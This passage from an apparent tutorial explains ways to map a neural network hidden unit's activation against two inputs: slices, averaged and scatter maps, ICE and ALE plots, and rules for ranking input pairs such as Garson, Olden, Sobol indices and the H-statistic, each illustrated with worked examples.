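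Trained weights are rarely equal, and a pair with large weights accounts for more of the unit's response, which is one reason to rank pairs before plotting them. A unit with 784 inputs has 784 × 783/2 = 306,936 pairs. Viewing one map per pair for one second each would take three and a half days and would cover only one slice per pair. Even with just ten inputs at 20 levels each, every pair has 20⁸, or about 26 billion, slices, one for each setting of the other eight inputs.

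### Slices, averages and real data

Most research on how to treat the other inputs concerns plots of a model's output. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the averaged version, which he called a partial dependence plot, to interpret models built from many decision trees. He noted that it works for any "black box" method, including neural networks. It is still used today, for example as part of a training method in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026). A hidden unit's activation is also a number computed from the inputs, so the same formulas apply to it.

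Let h be the unit's activation, and let x_C stand for all the inputs that are not on the axes. With N data points, the three treatments are:

- slice: h(x₁, x₂, c), with one set of held values c
- averaged map: (1/N) Σₙ h(x₁, x₂, x_C⁽ⁿ⁾), where x_C⁽ⁿ⁾ holds the unplotted values of data point n
- conditional average: the mean of h over the data points whose own first two inputs are close to (x₁, x₂)

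A scatter map shows the individual activations that the conditional average summarizes, and it needs only one run of the network per data point. An averaged map needs one run per data point for every cell, because it combines the cell's x₁ and x₂ with each data point's values for the other inputs. With 1,000 data points and a 20-by-20 grid, the averaged map takes 400,000 runs instead of 1,000.

| Treatment | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
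|---|---|---|
| Slice | How does the activation change with x₁ and x₂ if everything else stays at c? | Other held values may give a different picture |
| Averaged map | What is the mean activation if we set x₁ and x₂ and let the rest vary as in the data? | Opposite responses cancel, and some combinations never occur |
| Scatter map or conditional average | What activation goes with these values of x₁ and x₂ in real data? | Unplotted inputs that vary along with x₁ or x₂ may cause the pattern |

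Friedman identifies two cases in which the average fully describes how a function depends on the plotted inputs. The function is either the sum or the product of two parts, one that depends only on the plotted inputs and one that depends only on the others. The pre-activation of a first-layer unit is such a sum, so its averaged map is identical to a slice with the other inputs held at their means.

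The activation function breaks this equality. In the four-input example, let x₃ and x₄ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. At the plotted point (0, 0), one combination gives a pre-activation of 2 and the others give negative values, so the mean activation is 0.5. A slice that fixes x₃ and x₄ at their mean of 0.5 has a pre-activation of −1 at the same point, so its activation is 0.

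Averaging also blurs sharp transitions. Suppose the unit with 784 equal weights has such a steep sigmoid that its output is practically always 0 or 1. Its averaged map still looks like a faint, graded response, rising from about 0.45 at (0, 0) to 0.55 at (1, 1), because moving across the map slightly increases the share of settings of the other inputs in which the unit is on.

For a ReLU unit, an average of 0.5 could mean an activation of 0.5 in every setting, or 5 in one setting out of ten and 0 in the rest. A second map showing how often the unit is on distinguishes these cases.

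An averaged map can even have a pattern that no slice has. If x₃ is 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half, the averaged map of the second-layer unit described earlier is (x₁ + x₂)/2. Its contours are diagonal, as if the unit added the two inputs, but the unit responds to only one of them for any one data point.

### Three-input parity

Parity extends XOR to more inputs. The correct answer is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. With three inputs, the map of x₁ and x₂ depends entirely on x₃.

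| x₁, x₂ | Slice with x₃ = 0 | Slice with x₃ = 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first slice is XOR and the second is its inverse. Either slice alone describes the unit correctly for half the inputs and gives the opposite of the correct output for the other half. Averaging the two slices produces a flat map, like that of a unit that ignores both inputs, even though flipping either input always changes this unit's output.

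A small extension of the earlier ReLU network for XOR computes this function. With s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, a second-layer unit can take the value

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

which is 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. On the unit square, the slice with x₃ = 0 has a ridge along x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the slice with x₃ = 1 has a valley there. The two slices add up to 1 at every point, so the average is 0.5 across the whole square as well as at its corners.

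Holding x₃ at its mean of 0.5, a value it never takes in this task, is no better. That slice has a ridge along x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and a valley along x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and it equals 0.5 at all four corners.

The averaged map also depends on the data. If x₃ is on in a fraction q of the data points, the average is q where XOR is 0 and 1 − q where XOR is 1. The map looks like a somewhat faded XOR when q is 0.2 and like a faded inverse of XOR when q is 0.8. Two people with different data sets could therefore publish opposite descriptions of the same unit.

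On a scatter map, each corner has some data points with an activation of 0 and some with an activation of 1. These points overlap exactly, so only the colour of the last one drawn is visible. Moving each point by a small random amount reveals the mixture, which indicates that at least one input not plotted also affects the activation.

Models trained on real data can have the same kind of cancellation. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) analyses a model of depression scores for 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment did not change the predicted score. For individual patients, though, switching treatments changed the prediction by up to 3 points in either direction, a range that Goldstein and colleagues call highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results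 with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

### Inputs that vary together

Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be bright or dark together. An averaged map does not account for this, because it sets the plotted pixels to each pair of values in turn and leaves their neighbours unchanged. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a medical example in which a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy. Methods that vary one input independently of the rest then test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

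Scatter maps use only real combinations, but they have a different problem. Two units illustrate it on data where x₁ and x₃ are both 0 in half the points and both 1 in the other half. The first unit, ReLU(x₃), ignores x₁. The second, ReLU(x₁ − x₃), would respond if x₁ were on and x₃ off, which never happens.

| Unit | Map | Activation at x₁ = 0 | Activation at x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₃) | Scatter map | 0 | 1 |
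| ReLU(x₃) | Averaged map | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₃) | Scatter map | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₃) | Averaged map | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first unit, the scatter map makes x₁ look decisive, although its weight is zero. The averaged map correctly shows no dependence on x₁. For the second unit, the scatter map is more useful, because the averaged map shows a response to x₁ even though the unit never activates on the inputs the network receives.

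The problem with scatter maps is well known in plots of model outputs. Friedman rejected the conditional average for this reason, and *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the conditional average can show an effect for an input with no predictive power. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compares it to a regression that omits a relevant variable and attributes that variable's effect to the ones that remain.

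For a first-layer unit, correlation between inputs can rotate the edge on a map of the conditional average, whereas changing the fixed values of the other inputs in a slice never does. Suppose z = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ and, among data points with a given x₁ and x₂, the mean of x₃ is 0.9x₁. The conditional average of z is then x₁ + x₂ + 1.8x₁, or 2.8x₁ + x₂. The edge slopes at about 70 degrees on a map of this average, compared with 45 degrees in a slice. Reading weights from the map gives 2.8 for x₁, although the true weight is 1. The map can still be a good guide to the expected activation when only x₁ and x₂ are known.

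Apley tested how much harm the unrealistic combinations do in practice, using small neural networks with ten hidden units. He generated 200 data points close to the line x₁ = x₂, with a target of x₁ + x₂² plus a little noise, trained a network, and repeated this with 50 fresh data sets. The networks predicted nearly as well as the noise allowed, but many of the averaged plots were too inaccurate to help find the true effects. This is because the averages include the networks' behaviour away from the line, where there was almost no data to constrain it.

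Hooker and Mentch found something similar in neural networks with 20 hidden units and ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. The networks' plots varied more from run to run than they did with independent inputs, and some curves diverged considerably from the true relationship. Plots for a plain linear model did not have these problems. Correlation distorts the plots most when the model is also flexible enough to give odd outputs where it has no data.

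These experiments compare a model's output with a known correct answer. A hidden unit's activation has no correct value, so its response to an unrealistic input isn't an error, although training did little to determine it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that unrealistic inputs cause problems when studying a model's behaviour on realistic data but can be the right choice when studying its sensitivity outside that data.

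Molnar and colleagues add that an evenly spaced grid can produce unrealistic values even when the inputs are independent. If most values of an input lie between 0 and 1 but a few are near 100, most grid points fall between the two groups, where there is no data. Placing grid points at percentiles of the data avoids this, but equal distances along the axis then no longer represent equal changes in the input.

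The choice between treatments will often matter. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes highly correlated inputs as the usual case in this kind of modelling and reports that importance scores based on the two kinds of average often differ drastically.

### Several slices side by side

The simplest remedy for a misleading slice is to draw more slices. Statisticians call a set of slices shown side by side a trellis plot. *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization* (Zhang and Apley, 2023) describes this plot as clear and fairly complete for three inputs but cumbersome for more, because the inputs held fixed can take too many combinations of values. For parity, two slices are enough for three on/off inputs, but ten would need 2⁸ = 256 slices.

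To check his averaged plots with less computation, Friedman suggests drawing one slice for each of a few randomly chosen data points, with the unplotted inputs fixed at that point's values, and comparing the slices with the average. Values from one real data point are known to occur together, whereas a list of means may describe an input that could never occur. For example, a 784-pixel image with every pixel at its mean is a grey blur.

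A few slices can still miss an uncommon map shape. If one data point in ten gives a map with a different shape, nine random slices have a 39% chance of missing all of them, and it takes 29 slices to bring that chance below 5%. Random slices also don't solve the problem of correlated inputs, because the plotted pair still takes values that may not fit the held ones. It helps to mark each slice's own data point, since the map is most realistic near it.

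### One curve per data point

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced, let readers compare many more settings at once. Each curve starts from one data point and shows how the result changes as a single input varies. Averaging all the curves gives the one-input version of an averaged map.

The curves are parallel if the input's effect adds to the effects of the others. If they cross or have different slopes, the input interacts with an unplotted one. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulated example, the average is almost flat, while the individual curves rise or fall steeply depending on a third input. For the pre-activation of a first-layer unit, the curves are parallel straight lines. After ReLU, they bend at different places and are no longer parallel, so the activation function alone creates an interaction.

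Goldstein and colleagues also mark each data point's actual value on its curve, which shows where the curve extends beyond the data. They did this for a neural network with three hidden units that predicted quality scores for about 5,000 white wines. On average, the predicted score rose steadily with pH. But for many low-alcohol wines, it fell and then rose, and no data points lay on the rising part. Goldstein and colleagues think the network probably carried the upward trend over from high-alcohol wines.

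These curves have one input axis instead of two. With two inputs, each curve would become a surface, and a hundred surfaces on one plot would be unreadable. Goldstein and colleagues instead colour each curve by the value of a second input. The colours can show whether that input changes the effect of the first, but the plot is no longer a two-input map. Too many curves can also overcrowd the plot, so Goldstein and colleagues showed only some of them in the wine example.

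### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), Apley's method, is aimed at correlated inputs. For a single input x₁ it works as follows.

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals that contain about the same number of data points.
2. For each data point, run the network with x₁ at the lower end of its interval and again at the upper end, leaving all other inputs at that point's own values.
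3. Average the differences between the two results within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right.

The ALE method moves x₁ only within a narrow interval, so the combinations stay close to real data. It also averages differences, so it does not attribute to x₁ the effect of an input that varies with it. For the function x₁ + x₂², the x₂² term is the same at both ends of the interval and drops out of the difference. In Apley's test with 50 data sets, the ALE plots were close to the true effects every time. The method helps less with an input that is only ever 0 or 1, because the smallest possible step still takes it from one value to the other.

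With two inputs, the intervals become rectangular cells, and the method takes a difference of differences at the corners of each cell:

[h(right, top) − h(left, top)] − [h(right, bottom) − h(left, bottom)]

It averages this over the data points in the cell, adds up the averages across the map, and subtracts the effects of each input alone. This takes four runs per data point however fine the grid is, whereas an averaged map on a 50-by-50 grid takes 2,500. In Apley's example with census data on 30,162 people, a two-input ALE plot took about 15 seconds, while an averaged plot on a much coarser 20-by-20 grid took 35 minutes.

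A two-input ALE plot shows only the interaction between the inputs, so it is blank for the pre-activation of any first-layer unit, however large the weights. In the census example, effects are measured in the log-odds that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For 75-year-olds, the interaction falls by 0.5 as weekly working hours go from 35 to 80, so working longer seems to lower their chances. Once Apley adds back the effect of hours alone, the total rises by about 0.6 over the same range. Comparing an ALE plot with an ordinary two-input map requires adding both single-input effects back in.

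Cells without data are another difficulty because they have no differences to average. The map is a running total, so a gap affects everything beyond it. Apley marks such cells in black on the census plot.

ALE is also an average, so opposite effects can cancel. For three-input parity with every combination equally common, the difference of differences is −2 when x₃ is 0 and +2 when x₃ is 1. These average to 0, so the ALE plot is as flat as the averaged map. Separate plots for x₃ = 0 and x₃ = 1 would show both patterns, but to draw them you have to know or guess that x₃ is the input to separate by.

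## Choosing which two inputs to plot

A unit with many inputs has too many pairs to look at, so people use rules to choose which pair to plot. Some rank the inputs individually and plot the top two, while others score each pair. The two approaches can produce completely different maps of the same unit.

A small example with a known answer makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose a unit has four independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and its activation is

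h = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃x₄

The product x₃x₄ is +1 when x₃ and x₄ match and −1 when they differ. A ReLU network can compute h from six first-layer units, because x₁ = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), x₂ can be written the same way, and x₃x₄ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄) + ReLU(−x₃ − x₄) − 1 when x₃ and x₄ are each +1 or −1. The unit h is in the second layer, with weights of 3, −3, 2, −2, 4 and 4, a bias of −4 and no activation function.

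A map of x₁ and x₂ is a plain ramp. A map of x₃ and x₄ is high at the two corners where the inputs match and low at the other two. This shows that the unit compares x₃ with x₄, which no map of x₁ and x₂ would reveal.

### Inputs that the task names

The simplest rule is to plot the variables that the task names, as operand plots do. Adding two numbers requires both of them, so a unit that helps with addition probably depends on at least one. The rule takes no computation, and the axes mean something to the reader. It can also work for tabular data. In a data set of California house prices, longitude and latitude are an obvious pair, and *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) found a strong interaction between them in a trained network.

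When inputs have no individual meaning, as with pixels, knowing the task doesn't help you choose which two to plot. Tsang and colleagues also trained a network to tell the letters A to M from N to Z using 16 measurements of each letter's image, and every pair of inputs seemed to interact, so no pair was an obvious choice.

A hypothesis can also be incomplete. Someone who expects the example unit to depend on x₁ and x₂ will see a clean ramp that seems to confirm it. A scatter map on the same axes would raise doubts, because the activation is 9 for half the data points at the corner (1, 1) and 1 for the other half.

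### Every pair at once

*HyperSlice* (van Wijk and van Liere, 1993) avoids the choice by showing every pair of inputs. It arranges the plots in a matrix with one row and one column per input. Each panel off the diagonal is a slice with two different inputs on its axes, and each panel on the diagonal plots the function against a single input. All the slices pass through one setting of the inputs, called the current point, which lies at the centre of every panel. Each pair appears twice, with its axes swapped, so four inputs give six different maps.

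The reader can drag any panel to move the current point, and the other panels update. Van Wijk and van Liere find it very instructive to watch one panel while dragging another that shares neither of its axes. In the example, moving x₄ from +1 to −1 reverses the slope along x₃ in the panel for x₁ and x₃, so the reader can see that x₃ and x₄ interact even without looking at the panel for that pair.

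Plotting every pair of ten inputs takes little computation, 28,125 runs of the function with 25 grid points per axis. Screen space runs out much sooner, as the following arithmetic shows for a square display 1,000 pixels wide.

| Inputs | Different pairs | Width of each panel in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 250 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 |
| 20 | 190 | 50 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 20 |
| 784 | 306,936 | 1.3 |

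At 50 inputs, a map on a 20-by-20 grid has one pixel per cell. Readers would struggle with far fewer inputs, because they have to compare the panels as well as make them out. About ten inputs is probably the practical limit for careful reading, though readers might still spot an unusual panel with 20. Van Wijk and van Liere demonstrated the display on a function of four inputs. The matrix also covers only one unit, so a layer of 100 units needs 100 matrices.

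In *Sliceplorer*, Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller (2017) object that the matrix's panels shrink quickly as inputs are added and that it shows the surroundings of only one point at a time. They instead draw one plot per input and overlay curves from many points spread evenly through the input space. Doknic and Möller used this layout for networks with a few dozen weights.

In the example, all the curves for x₁ are parallel. Half the curves for x₃ rise and half fall, so x₃ interacts with another input, but the curves don't show which one. Torsney-Weir and colleagues acknowledge that their plots lose two-input interactions, and partly compensate by highlighting all the curves that belong to one point. One-input curves work well as a first step before a matrix, because they can narrow 50 inputs down to the few whose curves are not parallel, and the matrix can then show every pair of those.

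### The largest weights

For a first-layer unit, a quick rule is to plot the two inputs with the largest incoming weights, ignoring their signs. The inputs must be on a common scale, because the size of a weight depends on how its input is measured. If a length is converted from metres to millimetres, its weight must be a thousand times smaller to have the same effect. Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation removes this dependence. If the inputs are independent, the two largest products, again ignoring signs, belong to the pair that accounts for the most variance in the pre-activation.

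Multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation also removes some meaningless weights. In a set of handwritten digits, a corner pixel may be 0 in every image. The training error then never changes that pixel's weight, which can keep a large random starting value. The pixel's standard deviation is 0, so the product is 0.

The ranking can still mislead when inputs are correlated. Two neighbouring pixels with weights of +5 and −5 rank highest, but if their values are nearly always equal, their contributions nearly always cancel.

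A unit in a later layer has no direct weights from the inputs, so the usual methods multiply weights along each path from an input to the unit. Let w_ji be the weight from input i to first-layer unit j, and v_j the weight from unit j to the unit under study. Two common scores for input i are

Garson: Σⱼ (|w_ji| / Σₖ |w_jk|) × |v_j|

Olden: Σⱼ w_ji v_j

Garson's method then divides each score by the total over all inputs to give percentages. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of plant biomass, writes this version out in full. Garson's method ignores signs, so it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the activation. Olden's method keeps the signs. If the units had no activation functions, its total for an input would equal the slope of the later unit's response to that input.

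In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested such scores on simulated data, where they knew each input's true importance. Earlier comparisons had used real data, where nobody knows the correct ranking. Olden's method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the others ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Garson's method, the one ecologists used most, did worst. But *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, published in the same journal in 2015, argues that most systematic comparisons of these methods have characteristic shortcomings.

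Olden's method can miss inputs that matter, as it does for the example unit. The paths from x₁ contribute 1 × 3 and −1 × −3, for a total of 6. The paths from x₃ contribute 1 × 4 and −1 × 4, for a total of 0. The method therefore gives x₃ and x₄ no importance, even though flipping either of them always changes h by 8, more than flipping x₁ or x₂ does. Garson's method gives x₁ 33% and x₂, x₃ and x₄ 22% each, so those three tie for the second axis.

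*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) identifies the general weakness of both methods, which is that they consider only the weights. A path may go through a ReLU unit that is off for every real input, or a sigmoid unit that is always near 1. Such a unit passes on little or no change in the input, but both methods still count the path in full.

### Gradient size

Gradients depend on the activation functions and the data. The partial derivative of a unit's activation with respect to one input is the slope of the activation when only that input changes. Pizarroso and colleagues' software package, NeuralSens, computes this derivative for a network's output at every data point and summarizes it by its mean, standard deviation and root mean square. The same calculation works for a hidden unit. Like weights, gradients also depend on input scale, so Pizarroso and colleagues recommend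 normalizing the inputs first.

The way you summarize the derivatives can change which inputs rank highest. For the formula 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃x₄, the derivative with respect to x₃ is 4x₄, which is +4 for half the data and −4 for the other half. Its mean is 0, but its root mean square is 4, compared with 3 for x₁. A mean near zero with a large standard deviation indicates that an input's effect changes direction, because either the response is curved or the input interacts with another.

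Pizarroso and colleagues claim that all networks that predict accurately enough will have the same derivatives, however they were built or trained, but this fails for inputs that take only a few values. The ReLU network for the example agrees with the formula at all 16 possible inputs but has different slopes. When x₃ and x₄ differ, x₃ + x₄ is exactly 0, where both ReLU units have a kink and software usually reports a slope of 0. The root mean square for x₃ therefore drops from 4 to 2.8, and x₁ ranks first. For on/off inputs, flipping the input and recording the change is safer. Hidden units pose a further problem. Their activations have no correct values to match, so two equally accurate networks can contain units with quite different slopes.

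Steep units cause a similar error. The activation σ(20x₁) goes from almost 0 to almost 1 as x₁ goes from −1 to +1, but its slope at both values is about 0.00000004. If the activation were σ(20x₁) + 0.01x₂, a ranking by gradient would put x₂ first, although flipping x₂ changes the activation by only 0.02 and flipping x₁ changes it by almost 1.

### Shares of variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of a function among its inputs and their interactions. The first-order index of an input is found in three steps:

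1. Fix the input at one of its values and average the activation over all the other inputs.
2. Repeat this for each value of the input, and compute the variance of these averages.
3. Divide by the total variance of the activation.

In the example, the average activation is 3 when x₁ = 1 and −3 when x₁ = −1, so its variance is 9. For x₂ the variance is 4. For x₃ the average is 0 at both values, because x₄ makes the product term positive half the time and negative the other half. The average for x₄ is 0 at both values for the same reason. The product term has a variance of 16, so the total variance is 9 + 4 + 16 = 29. The shares are 31% for x₁, 14% for x₂, and 0 for x₃ and x₄.

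The interaction between x₃ and x₄ accounts for the remaining 55% of the variance. Ranking single inputs by their first-order index would select x₁ and x₂, whose map accounts for 45% of the variance and contains no interaction. The largest part of the unit's response can't appear in any plot of averages against one input, but an averaged map of x₃ and x₄ shows it clearly.

A total index avoids this mistake by adding an input's own share to the share of every interaction that involves it. The table compares the single-input rules on the example ReLU network.

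| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Inputs it would plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olden | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | x₁ and x₂ |
| Garson | 33% | 22% | 22% | 22% | x₁ and any other |
| Mean gradient | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | x₁ and x₂ |
| Root mean square gradient | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | x₁ and either x₃ or x₄ |
| First-order index | 31% | 14% | 0 | 0 | x₁ and x₂ |
| Total index | 31% | 14% | 55% | 55% | x₃ and x₄ |

The total indices add up to 155% because x₃ and x₄ are each credited with the whole of their shared 55%. They also don't show which inputs belong together. For a unit that computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, all four total indices are 50%, so x₁ and x₃ fit the rule as well as x₁ and x₂ do, even though the averaged map for x₁ and x₃ is flat. Scoring each pair by the variance of its averaged map solves this problem but requires computing a score for every pair.

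These shares assume independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, part of the variance could be attributed to any of several inputs, and different definitions of the shares divide it differently. The activation function also changes the shares. If the example unit ends in a ReLU, x₁ falls to 24%, x₂ to 11% and the pair (x₃, x₄) to 42%. Nearly all of the remaining 23% comes from interactions among three inputs, which no averaged map of two inputs can show.

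### Ranking pairs by interaction

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, score pairs directly with what is now called the H-statistic. Let F_jk be the averaged map of inputs j and k, and F_j and F_k the averaged curves for each input alone, all shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

H² = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²

where both sums run over the data points. H² is the fraction of the averaged map's variance that the two separate curves can't explain. In the example, it is 1 for (x₃, x₄) and 0 for (x₁, x₂).

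If the coefficient were 0.04 instead of 4, H² for (x₃, x₄) would still be 1, although the interaction would account for only about 0.01% of the unit's variance. Friedman and Popescu point out that their statistic can be large for interactions with little influence, and they suggest replacing the denominator with the variance of the whole function. With the coefficient at 4, this gives 16/29, or 55%, the same as the pair's share of variance. The change also helps when neither input has any effect, because the original H² is then zero divided by zero and its estimate can take almost any value.

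Computing the statistic takes many model runs. With 1,000 data points, the averaged map alone takes a million runs for each pair, because each of its 1,000 values is an average over 1,000 runs. Friedman and Popescu therefore first test whether each input interacts with anything else, and examine pairs only for inputs that do. They tried this on artificial data with 100 inputs, of which eight affected the target. The first stage correctly identified the five inputs that interacted with others, and the second showed that x₁ interacted with x₂ and x₃, and x₄ with x₅. Their model was a collection of simple rules with linear terms, but the calculation works for any function.

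The pairwise version of H² fails on parity. With three inputs, every averaged map is flat, so the variance that H² divides by is zero. The first-stage version does detect the interaction, because it compares each input with all the others together.

Mixed second derivatives give a score that takes less computation. ∂²h/∂xⱼ∂xₖ measures how the slope along one input changes as the other input changes, and for a smooth function it is zero everywhere exactly when the two inputs don't interact. In the example formula, it is 4 for (x₃, x₄) and 0 for every other pair. For a first-layer sigmoid unit, it equals wⱼwₖσ″(z), where σ″ is the second derivative of the sigmoid. Since σ″(z) is the same for every pair, the ranking picks the two largest weights.

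This score doesn't work for ReLU networks because they consist of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero inside each piece and undefined at the creases. Finite differences do work. The difference of differences used in ALE plots, taken over the full step from −1 to +1 in both inputs, is 16 for (x₃, x₄) and 0 for the other five pairs. Averaging the squared differences over many data points keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, so the score also detects interactions in parity. With 1,000 data points, computing the score takes 4,000 runs of the network per pair. But large steps in correlated inputs can produce combinations that never occur in the data.

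Tsang and colleagues score pairs from the weights alone, without running the network. Their method adds up, over all first-layer units s,

z_s × min(|w_sj|, |w_sk|)

Here z_s is the unit's influence on the output, which we compute by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and summing the products. To score pairs for a later hidden unit instead of the output, we would end the paths at that unit. In the example, only two first-layer units receive more than one input, and both receive x₃ and x₄, so that pair scores 4 + 4 = 8 and every other pair scores 0.

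Tsang and colleagues justified using the smaller weight by approximating a ReLU unit with two inputs and no bias by a quadratic function on the square from −1 to 1. The coefficient of x₁x₂, which measures the interaction, is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight. If the weights are 10 and 0.1, doubling the smaller one doubles the interaction, but doubling the larger one barely changes it.

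Tsang and colleagues tested their method on ten artificial functions, each with ten inputs. They measured how often a pair that truly interacts scores higher than one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method averaged 0.92 and the H-statistic 0.76. They computed the H-statistic from a separately fitted rule-based model, so these scores don't show that it would do worse on the same network. On a problem with 1,000 inputs, far too many for a matrix of panels, their method still scored 0.98.

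The weight-based score can also indicate an interaction that doesn't exist. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) is always positive, so it equals x₁ + x₂ + 3 and the inputs don't interact. But the score ignores the bias, so it is the same as for ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Tsang and colleagues give another example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which equals z because the two interactions cancel. They consider an exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. Running the finite-difference score on the top-ranked pairs would reveal both errors with little computation.

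Correlated inputs are a problem for all these methods. Friedman and Popescu explain that a model can represent a curved effect of one input as an interaction between that input and a correlated one, with almost the same predictions. Although such an interaction doesn't exist in the world, the unit may still compute it, and in that case a map of the unit should show it.

### One striking map out of thousands

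Searching many maps and publishing the best one exaggerates the result, however good the selection rule is. A layer of 500 units with ten inputs has 22,500 combinations of unit and input pair. If a pattern appears by chance in one map out of a thousand, about 22 of these maps will show it.

Scores have the same problem. Suppose 100 inputs are unrelated to a unit's activation, and someone uses 200 data points to correlate the activation with the product of each pair. A single correlation would typically be within about 0.07 of zero, but the largest of the 4,950 would be around 0.27, and searching 100 such units would raise it to about 0.34. The scatter map for that pair would look like a weak but real interaction. On 200 fresh data points, the same pair would have a correlation near zero.

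Fresh data is the right check for scatter maps, averaged maps and any score estimated from data. This means choosing the unit and the pair using one half of the data, then drawing the map from the other half. Fresh data can't help with a slice, which needs no data beyond the values at which the other inputs are held, so it will look the same. A slice accurately shows how the unit responds, but searching through many units and pairs may make an ordinary unit seem remarkable.

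For slices, a better comparison is with random units. Any first-layer unit has a straight edge, even if its weights are random, and random second-layer units can produce bands and corners. The comparison has to repeat the whole search, because it would be unfair to compare the trained network's best map with a typical random one. This means scoring every unit and pair in the same way in perhaps 20 networks of the same design with random weights, and keeping the best map from each. If those maps look as striking as the trained network's best map, the pattern is no evidence that training produced it.

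Friedman and Popescu use a stricter version of this idea for the H-statistic. They generate artificial data sets (ten in their example) that keep the original inputs but have a target without interactions, refit the whole model to each, and record the resulting values of H. Unit 17 in one training run of a neural network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so the fair comparison is again between the highest scores in each network.

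Choosing units before seeing their maps, as Nikankin and colleagues did, also reduces the problem. If there was a search, the caption should give the number of units and pairs it covered.

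## Replacing the two inputs with combinations or stimulus properties

If a unit responds to hundreds of pixels, even the best pair of them accounts for little of its response. Each axis of the map can instead be a weighted sum of many inputs, so that a step along it changes all of them together. Researchers can also generate the inputs from chosen properties, such as the angle and radius of a curve, and use those properties as the axes.

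### Directions in input space

A direction u is a list with one number per input, and u·x is the weighted sum u₁x₁ + … + u_d x_d. If there are two directions u and v and a function g such that

h(x) = g(u·x, v·x)

for every input x, then a map over u·x and v·x loses nothing. Any two inputs that fall on the same point of this map have the same activation, so there is nothing left to hold fixed or average over.

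A first-layer unit's activation depends on the input along only one direction, given by its weights, because h = f(w·x + b). For the earlier unit with 784 equal weights, two pixels accounted for 0.26% of the squared weight, while an axis for total image brightness accounts for all of it. The plot along that axis is just the curve of the activation function. First-layer units differ mostly in their direction, so with pixels it is more useful to display the weights as an image.

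A second-layer unit depends on at most as many directions as it has first-layer units feeding into it, and sometimes on far fewer. The example network from the previous section has four inputs and six first-layer units, but its second-layer unit computes

h = A + 4|B| − 4, where A = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and B = x₃ + x₄

A map over A and B accounts for all of this unit's variance, compared with 55% for the best pair of single inputs. It shows a V-shaped valley along the line B = 0, with a floor that rises as A increases. An axis like "the sum of x₃ and x₄" is easy to explain, but one that combines 784 inputs with different weights usually isn't.

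### Axes taken from the data

Principal component analysis is a common way to reduce many inputs to two. The first principal component is the direction along which a data set varies most, and the second is the most variable direction at right angles to the first. The calculation uses only the data, so every unit in a network gets the same two axes, whatever it responds to.

A unit may respond to a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are x₁ = c + d and x₂ = c − d, where c, the shared brightness, and d are independent, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The first principal component is the sum of the pixels and accounts for 99% of the variance. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a simple edge detector, equals ReLU(2d), so it depends only on d, which accounts for the other 1%. In whole photographs, the top two components mostly describe broad areas of light and dark,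 so an averaged map with these components as its axes could be almost one colour for a unit that detects fine detail.

For a first-layer unit, you can check whether this has happened by calculating the share of the pre-activation's variance that the map can account for. If component k has direction e_k (of length 1) and variance λ_k, it contributes λ_k(w·e_k)² to that variance. The share is the sum of the two plotted components' contributions divided by the total for all components. In the example with two pixels, the first component's share is zero.

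Another option is to draw the plane that passes through three data points p₁, p₂ and p₃:

x = p₁ + s(p₂ − p₁) + t(p₃ − p₁)

The axes are s and t. The three data points lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the triangle between them contains their blends. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use such planes in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* to examine the outputs of networks with many inputs. They take the three points from the training data so that the slice passes through a region of plausible inputs. For networks with several outputs, they plot one randomly chosen output at a time. The method works equally well for a hidden unit.

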